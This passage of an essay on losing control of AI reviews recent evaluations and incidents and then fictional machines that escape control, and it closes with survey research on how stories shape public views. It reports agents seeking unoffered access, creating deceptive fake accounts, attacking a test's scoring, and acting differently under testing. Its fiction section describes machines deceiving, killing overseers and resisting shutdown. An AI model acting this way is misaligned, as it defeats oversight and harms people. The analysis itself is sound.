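How long that reason lasts depends on how fast models improve, which depends in turn on whether AI is now speeding up AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

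A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported his comments, from an interview published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements may not contradict each other. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the old rate. The situation may also have changed in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have given a more exciting answer because the interview was about new products.

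The people who steer the changes behind the 88% figure slow the work down, but they also see what the AI is doing. If Google DeepMind removed them to go faster, it would lose some of its oversight.

METR's evidence from Anthropic is more worrying but harder to assess. METR (2026) reported in June, in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, that it had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) said that agents inside AI companies could finish software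 projects that take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check.

By November METR was more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The supporting evidence is mostly secret. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing it could make the danger worse. But the redactions leave the public having to trust METR on a matter where, by METR's own account, much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

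### The same year, read twice

People who already feared losing control see this year as confirmation. Agents looked for access that nobody had offered them and organised themselves in the hundreds, and people worked out why only afterwards. Models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable, and nothing has replaced it yet. The newest models may also behave well partly because they suspect they are being tested. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thinks Anthropic can succeed if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence. If the problems go well beyond that, he expects things to look grim for everyone.

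Sceptics attribute the same events to ordinary engineering faults. Someone left an internet connection open, someone else set impossible tasks, and companies switched off safeguards to see how well their models could hack. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. Nobody has reported lasting harm on the scale of a disaster, companies found and fixed the weaknesses, and later models did better. The normal-technology view would also predict Google DeepMind's steady progress, which leaves time to strengthen the safeguards. For a while Anthropic took a similar view, telling the US Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz notes that it later took back this statement.

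The sceptics are right about the harm so far, and right that better isolation would have prevented most of it. But while Amodei could say in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, that claim has been much harder to make about seeking access since July. The fake accounts in AISI's test were certainly deceptive. Neither incident, however, shows an agent seeking power for itself or trying to avoid correction.

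The two camps could agree on what evidence would settle more of this dispute. The sceptics' case would be stronger if test results held up when researchers suppressed a model's suspicion of being tested, or if a year of monitoring ordinary use found little. If the next generation of models is capable enough to be dangerous and METR still cannot confirm that the safeguards would hold, the case for worry will no longer depend on thought experiments.

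### What governments now ask for

Governments have started to treat human control of AI as a matter for negotiation. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independence would be the main change, since Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews and redact the evidence in another.

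Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements from the talks contained no such agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even in a written agreement, "involved" and "under human control" could describe an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. An earlier summit in September produced something more concrete, a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents.

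Britain has promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee such systems, but that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on companies.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

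## How fiction has portrayed machines that escape control

Writers imagined losing control of machines long before governments began to negotiate about it. When Alan Turing told his Manchester audience in 1951 to expect machines to take control, he was referring to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a novel then almost eighty years old. Most of the well-known stories since then are about people who cannot stop a machine, and in a few they also cannot find out why it acts as it does.

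### Butler's war on machines

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machines. People kept and improved the useful ones, much as nature selects animals, and gave them increasing power to regulate themselves. Butler thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for people. Humans would then live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans, and the machines would treat them well because they would still need people to repair them and build new ones.

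Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. If people could no longer do this, he wrote, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but Kulveit and colleagues are among those who now seriously defend the idea that people might be too dependent on machines to switch them off.

Butler later recalled that this article was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that gave up complicated machinery some five hundred years earlier, after a book against machines started a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The opponents of machines won, then wrecked the machines and burned the engineers' workshops, but they had invented new weapons to win. Anyone who wants to ban a powerful technology today faces a similar problem if rivals keep it.

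The traveller translates the old book in a chapter called *The Book of the Machines*. Its author fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to stop this change while they still can. He also doubts that people could safely rely on "the moral sense of any machine".

### A machine that nobody understands

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose control of a machine that isn't trying to rule them. They live underground, each in a single room, and get food, air, music and conversation by pressing buttons. Kuno, who has secretly visited the surface, tells his mother Vashti that people built the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine. The engineers who did are dead, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions they left.

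When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. She asks whether others have complained, and the committee refuses to answer. People gradually get used to the noises in the music, the stinking bathwater and the mouldy fruit. Then the beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Finally the whole system stops, and people die in the tunnels.

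In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a better off switch would be useless because people need the Machine to keep running and have lost the knowledge to repair it. Forster also anticipated a weakness in complaint procedures, which can let everyone report a fault that nobody is able to correct.

### The revolt of the robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the opening act, Harry Domin, who manages a factory that makes artificial workers, says that making them is the same as making petrol engines, so they must not feel happy or play the piano. He hopes to free everyone from drudgery.

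Ten years later, in the second act of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, governments have bought robots as soldiers, and the robots have killed more than 700,000 civilians. Women have stopped having babies. Universities ask for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, says that people would stone anyone who proposed ending production, because robots are so convenient. Then the robots issue a manifesto ordering one another to kill all human beings and return to work.

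The besieged managers cannot agree on the cause of the robots' revolt. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone's pursuit of profit and progress. Gall blames himself, because he secretly made a few hundred robots more like people. Domin's wife Helena had asked him to, hoping that they would hate humans less. Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that Gall changed about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, which customer demand determined.

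Critics usually describe the revolt in *R.U.R.* as one of exploited workers, and the robots have good reason to revolt. They work without pay, fight other people's wars and go to a "stamping mill" when they malfunction. But their leader, Radius, wants to be master over people rather than to be treated better. His character makes the play a poor model of how a machine might escape control, though the steps by which robots spread everywhere before the revolt are quite believable.

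The managers plan to bargain with the only formula for making robots, but Helena has burned it, and Gall cannot reconstruct it from memory. The robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands, and then beg him to rediscover how they were made. In the Czech original, a robot called Damon lets Alquist cut him open to look for the answer. As Kinyon (1999) notes in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, the translation that made the play popular in America left Damon out.

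Čapek made the robot revolt famous, but he thought a revolt of actual machines was absurd. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he protested that other people had turned his robots, which were products of chemistry, into metal dolls. He refused responsibility for the idea that "life, love, or rebellion could ever awaken in their cogwheels".

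### Asimov's objection

Isaac Asimov had read many robot stories by his late teens, and he called one kind "Robot-as-Menace". In the introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), he mocked these stories as a mixture of clanking and the moral that some things are not for man to know. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a scientist whose creation turns on him. Asimov thought of a robot as a tool, and people build safeguards into tools, such as the handle on a knife. Yann LeCun later made the same argument, using car brakes as his example.

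Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two.

In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics a storytelling device, because there would be no story if they worked perfectly. In "Runaround" (1942), for example, two men on Mercury casually send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the order is weak and the robot's self-protection rule is strong, it runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. The robot is harmless, but the men will die without the selenium.

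Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows what can go wrong when machines follow their law without any conflict. The law requires his robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away sharp tools, forbid dangerous sports and do all the work. When people become unhappy, the robots drug them or operate on their brains. Their inventor tries to destroy the computer that controls them, but they have shielded it because without it they could not protect people.

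### "The matter admits of no explanation"

Asimov came closest to writing about explanations in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines direct the world economy, and war and hunger have ended. Then small errors appear. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 tons, and a canal in Mexico is two months late.

The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, asks the head of research to check the Machines and learns that no human can. Mathematicians built a brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and so on for ten steps. I. J. Good published his argument about machines designing better machines fifteen years after the story appeared. When Byerley gives a Machine all the data on the steel and asks what went wrong, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation."

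Byerley suspects that opponents of the Machines are committing sabotage, perhaps by ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience would not work, because the Machines would learn how far each manager strays from their instructions and adjust the next ones to compensate. She thinks the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, to move their opponents into jobs where those people can do no harm. For the Machines, the first law has become a duty to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they protect themselves first. They withhold the explanation because learning that humans no longer run their own affairs would hurt people's pride.

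Byerley thinks this is horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Nothing in the story shows whether she is right about the Machines' motives, because Machines that cared only about staying in power would also push their critics aside and refuse to say why. Calvin relies on the first law and a lifetime of working with simpler robots, and she admits she is guessing. The outcomes look excellent, which would satisfy someone who judges AI only by results, but the Machines also control what happens to anyone who wants to change them.

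Asimov noticed that people can be opaque too, although, unlike the Machines, they can be dismissed by their employers. One official describes cotton buyers who grade a bale by feeling and even licking a tuft. The buyers cannot say what they are testing, so nobody can teach a Machine to do it.

### HAL and Colossus

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the antenna's control unit, but the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the unit. They go where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. When Bowman asks why, HAL replies that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman forces his way in and shuts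 HAL down. A recorded message then reveals to him the real purpose of the voyage, which HAL had known from the start.

The film does not explain why HAL went wrong, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, does in his novel of the same name. HAL's makers built it to handle information without distorting or concealing it, but its orders were to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. The strain caused HAL to make errors, which led the crew to consider disconnecting it. HAL then had two reasons to kill them. Killing them would stop them from switching it off before it completed the mission, and it would no longer have to deceive anyone.

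This story is subtler than one about a computer that goes mad. An explanation could have saved lives, because Bowman and Poole might have removed the conflict in HAL's instructions if they had known about it. But their employers had kept the secret from them and had ordered HAL to keep it too.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, has almost the opposite plot. The United States gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles so no one can start a war in panic or anger. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply so no enemy can interfere. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. The two computers first exchange mathematics, then quickly move to a language nobody else can follow. When the governments cut the line, both computers launch missiles until the leaders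 restore it. Engineers later try to disable the warheads in secret, but Colossus finds out and detonates two missiles in their silos.

Colossus then explains on television that its purpose is to prevent war, that it will do so by ruling the world, and that it will kill anyone who interferes. As far as the audience can tell, this is all true. People understand what Colossus is doing and why, just as Robert Morris understood his worm, but they have deliberately given up every means of stopping it.

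### Killers, prisoners and the Entity

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) supplied the best-known image of a hostile machine, a metal skeleton with red eyes. A computer called Skynet has sent it back from a future war to kill the resistance leader's mother. The film includes little about Skynet itself. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) describes Skynet as a system that becomes self-aware, sees humans as a threat and takes over. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet therefore has roughly the motive one would expect from the argument about instrumental goals, although most of the first film is a chase involving one nearly indestructible body.

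In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a technology company invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether Ava, a robot he has built, is conscious. Ava seems to fall in love with Caleb, and he helps her escape. Her maker then reveals that the real test was whether she could manipulate Caleb into helping her. She kills her maker, locks Caleb in and leaves. The audience never learns whether she felt anything for him. Caleb observed her closely for days, but she had something to gain from the impression she made. Researchers face a similar problem when a model picks up signs that it is being tested.

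The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, a program with no body. It fakes digital information so well that nobody can trust a screen, and it takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. It plans to survive the nuclear war in an underground data vault. The hero's team needs the program's original source code to trap it. This may be the film's least realistic idea, because the code of a modern AI system would not show what the system was going to do.

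### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, including non-fiction, and grouped their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The examples in the last column are additional illustrations.

| Hope | Matching fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Transcendence* (2014), in which a dying scientist's mind moves into a computer and his wife doubts that it is still him |
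| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *R.U.R.* |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | *The Machine Stops* |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners | *Colossus* |

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope about AI with the corresponding fear. A government that controls an automated arsenal has power over its enemies, but the arsenal becomes a threat if the government loses control of it. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* similarly reports that an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found control, or its loss, to be a recurring motif in films about AI.

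In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains why the hopes turn so easily into fears. The imagined machines need human qualities to do what people hope for, and these same qualities let them refuse. This describes Ava well but Colossus less well, because Colossus never refuses its task.

These findings may not apply everywhere. The Royal Society's account covers the English-speaking West, and *Scary Robots*, a survey of public attitudes that uses the four pairs, says the pairs describe English-language Western stories. Japan is the usual counterexample, because Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a robot child who first appeared in the early 1950s, protects people even when they treat robots badly. But Tezuka also wrote bleak stories about control. In the "Future" volume of his manga *Phoenix*, the last cities on Earth obey their computers in everything, and two of the computers disagree and order a war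 that destroys humanity.

In an old Chinese story in the *Liezi*, an artificer named Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that walks and sings like a man. When it winks at the king's concubines, the furious king is about to execute Yan Shi, who takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king removes its heart and finds that it can no longer speak, then removes its liver and finds that it can no longer see. He is delighted. Researchers use the same method when they suppress part of a neural network to see what changes.

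### Plots and the technical argument

The technical argument that people could lose control of a machine requires only a badly specified goal and a machine good enough at pursuing it. Films tend to add consciousness, hatred or a human body, and usually a moment when the machine turns against its makers.

| Story | What the machine does | Does the plot need hatred? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Breaks down after people forget how to repair it | No |
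| *R.U.R.* | Kills its masters | Yes |
| "With Folded Hands" | Protects people from every risk, including freedom | No |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Runs the economy and sidelines its critics | No |
| *2001* | Kills the crew to complete the mission and keep a secret | No |
| *Colossus* | Prevents war by threatening to destroy cities | No |
| *The Terminator* | Exterminates people because they might stop it | No, although it looks that way on screen |
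| *Ex Machina* | Deceives a tester in order to escape | No |

Stories about machines that escape control depend less on hatred than their reputation suggests, and more on giving the machine a body. The Royal Society gives three reasons why storytellers like bodies: people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. But a body also makes the danger look like something one could shoot or outrun. Baker quotes Bostrom's warning that treating superintelligence as if it were human is a rich source of misconceptions. *Apocalypse Delayed*, by Curtin, quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, who said at a public event on AI in films that AI could do a lot of harm, but not in the way these films show.

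"With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* fit the argument best. In both, the machine does what its makers asked for, resists correction because correction would interfere with the task, and needs no malice. Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) fits nearly as well, though it has no machine. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the word that stops it, and chops it in half, but both halves go on fetching water.

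Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that *Colossus* is implausible, because no sensible government would hand over all its missiles on the first day and make the decision irreversible. The film never shows Colossus doing a smaller job first. Forster and Čapek are more convincing because their characters give up control gradually, for comfort or profit, but Forster's ending depends on a universal breakdown and Čapek's on a robot that craves power. None of these writers imagined a motive as mundane as the one METR found behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents attacked mainly to learn how a test was scored.

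## Has fiction shaped what people expect of AI?

People who think the public worries too much about AI often blame films. They may mean that people know AI mainly through stories, that stories change people's opinions, or that stories change government policy. There is good evidence that stories supply many of the images people use to think about AI, though people have other sources too. The evidence that stories make people more afraid is weak. The evidence that stories change policy is mostly anecdotal, although one anecdote is convincing.

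### What comes to mind when people think of AI

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked for one word to describe AI, 37% thought of robots or androids. Another 11% thought of some future technology, often a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. When asked where they got their information about AI, 560 people named entertainment and 572 named the news, and many named both.

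Few of them expected the plots to come true. About half thought AI could replace human jobs, but only 19% thought it could take over the world and 7% that it could feel emotions. Helpful robots came to mind more often than killer robots. To prepare the survey, the researchers held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called a doomsday realistic, and this person had in mind a system much closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine than to Skynet, one that ruins the world by accident while optimising some product.

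British respondents mentioned fiction even less often. *Scary Robots* surveyed 1,078 people and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned a film, a television series or fiction in general. Yet 44% of respondents had come across the idea that AI might make computers more powerful than people, and 30% thought this likely, while 16% thought it unlikely. The question asked whether they had heard the idea "in the media or in conversation", so the survey doesn't show how many got it from a film.

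How often people mention fiction depends on how the question is worded. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, more than when people were asked to describe AI to a friend, perhaps because people describing AI to a friend try to define it. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

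Much higher figures come from unusual groups. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly. The researchers looked for volunteers on internet forums about science fiction and AI, then among their own contacts, and a third of the respondents had doctorates.

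Interviews show better than surveys how people use stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the rest in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

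Students drew on plenty of fiction to describe a bad future. Some just named a film, such as *The Matrix*, and assumed the interviewer would understand. They made only a few references to fiction when describing a good future, and most of those descriptions were short or vague. Students imagined better health care, or robots that did the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. They worry that people who cannot picture a good future in any detail will find it hard to argue for one.

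Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them still referred to it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it, presumably through jokes and other people's conversation.

But most of the students believed that science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because they thought films were so unfair to it. Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, but the interviews show how people can know these plots well and still expect something milder.

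Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. Yann LeCun relied on a similar association when he told his audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. If fiction can make a danger seem silly as well as frightening, it could either raise or lower concern overall.

### Do stories make people more afraid?

Suppose a survey finds that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI. The films may have frightened them, or people who already worried about machines may have chosen those films. Something else, such as age or an interest in technology, may affect both what people watch and what they fear. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart with a single survey. They can do better by questioning the same people twice, and better still by choosing at random who sees a story.

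In a survey by Nader and colleagues, people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Among those who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically, 24% believed it could take over, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. The researchers report a significant relationship, presumably because their test also included undecided people, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance, so the correlation may tell us little.

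Leaving out those with no view either way, 83% of people who found the films realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites a University of Texas study, evidently this one, as showing that entertainment strongly shapes perceptions of AI, but the survey does not support so strong a claim.

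Brewer and colleagues resurveyed 1,205 of their respondents about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 and checked which habits in March predicted a change by autumn. People who followed technology news had become somewhat more supportive. Watching science fiction made no significant difference by itself.

It did matter in combination with other habits. According to their estimates, each step up in how often people watched science fiction went with a change in support of about

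0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk.

Here "news" and "talk" measure how often someone follows technology news and discusses technology with other people. Both are 0 for less than a few times a month, 1 for a few times a month and 2 for a few times a week. For someone who discusses technology a few times a week but rarely follows the news, the result is

0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16,

so more science fiction goes with falling support. For someone who follows the news that often but rarely discusses it, the result is

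0.02 + 0.12 = +0.14,

and more science fiction goes with rising support. The researchers had expected the second pattern, because most news stories about AI at the time presented it as progress and might have encouraged viewers to remember the friendlier robots. But combinations of this kind explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later views. The timing also doesn't rule out a hidden cause, since people who enjoy discussing technology differ from others in many ways.

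On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe their survey experiment about weapons that can attack without a human decision. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to scare people. Young and Carpenter questioned a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen, putting this question before the ones about the weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half.

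Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and their opposition was stronger still when the questions about films came first. The films probably did affect how these fans answered, because other reasons for disliking such weapons would not explain why the order of the questions mattered. But this finding concerns a small subgroup's answer to one survey question, not a lasting fear.

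Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their opposition. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill. Carpenter had earlier written on a political science blog that people fear killer robots because killer robots are scary, whatever anyone calls them.

Later research suggests that images and arguments can strengthen each other. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people saw either menacing machines, such as Skynet, or helpful robots, together with a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger out of control. Support for AI was highest when a friendly picture accompanied the hopeful text and lowest when a menacing picture accompanied the alarming one. A newspaper that illustrates an article about AI risk with a metal skeleton may therefore make the article more frightening. But the experiment measured opinions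 just after people saw the material, and seeing a still picture is very different from watching films for years.

Fiction can also change political attitudes unrelated to fear of machines. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. These results are good evidence that stories can affect people's views, but they do not show that films about AI make people fear AI. They are also a reason not to guess a story's effect from its plot.

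### What Reagan and Biden watched

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the computer nearly launches real missiles. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot a few days later at a meeting about other matters and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

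In September 1984, after more than a year of official reviews, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications. The film probably started the review, or at least brought it forward, since its plot led the president to ask a specific question that officials then set out to answer.

They could answer quickly because experts had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer whom the *WarGames* screenwriters consulted, had warned in 1967 that computers people could reach remotely were not secure. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The directive also gave foreign espionage as a main reason for acting. The film brought an existing concern to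 the attention of the president, who might otherwise have heard about it later or not at all.

Reagan asked about the break-in in *WarGames*, and the directive dealt with people getting into computers, not with computers acting on their own. Yet the film is also partly about a machine that cannot tell a game from a war, which Norbert Wiener had warned about in 1960. The policy later came to depend on an ordinary dispute about which agency should be in charge. Congress objected to the power that the directive gave the National Security Agency over civilian systems, and in 1987 it passed a law that moved much of this work to the agency now called NIST.

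The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In its opening scenes, a rogue program called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

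This is one aide's partly joking recollection, and it leaves open that Biden was already worried about AI. The White House had published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. ChatGPT was released the next month, and the heads of the leading AI companies visited the White House in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed also said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard how software can copy a voice from a few seconds of recording. These demonstrations probably mattered more than the submarine in the film, because the order also covered labelling AI-generated content. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so any effect the film had on it was short-lived.

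Military officials use films as a shared vocabulary. Reynolds (2023) gives an example in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what is in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if those decisions are bad. Officials can thus use the same film to argue for caution about such weapons or for a race to build them.

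Reynolds worries that this talk draws attention away from less dramatic uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets, which already affect who lives and dies. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from quotations whether an official got an idea from a film or only used the film to explain it. The same difficulty arises with "Star Wars", the nickname of Reagan's missile defence programme. The film supplied the name, but the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the programme's advisory panel in 1985 because he did not trust the software.

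Stories may influence policy more through press coverage than through presidents. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that when the group began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. Carpenter thought the phrase "killer robots" affected media coverage, although it did not change public opinion of a ban. A campaign that gets more coverage may reach more politicians, but none of this evidence shows that a law changed as a result.

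### Do real events now matter more than films?

Today's fears about AI do not look much like film plots. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, a view that could come from worries about jobs, schools or fake videos. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a survey in which two-thirds of respondents wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's College London, emphasised concern about jobs, particularly for young people starting work.

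People also respond more to these nearer dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. If decades of films had left the public ready to panic about a takeover, warnings about extinction would probably have done better. But the test measured whether a message could mobilise people, and someone may believe a warning and still feel that nothing can be done.

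Concern about jobs is not new either. In *Scary Robots*, the British respondents worried more about people becoming redundant than about computers becoming more powerful than people. So it would be wrong to say that films first made people fear killer robots and real events later led them to fear unemployment.

People can now try AI for themselves. In Budapest, the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed before ChatGPT often had no experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri. Those interviewed afterwards relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and lost jobs. Some thought that using a chatbot had shown them the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so well. The researchers interviewed different students in each period, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind, but so many people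 started using AI in between that direct experience is a believable explanation for the difference.

Familiarity has not made people trust AI much more. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement as more people used AI. Respondents were most concerned about unintended consequences. The study does not settle whether media coverage causes such views.

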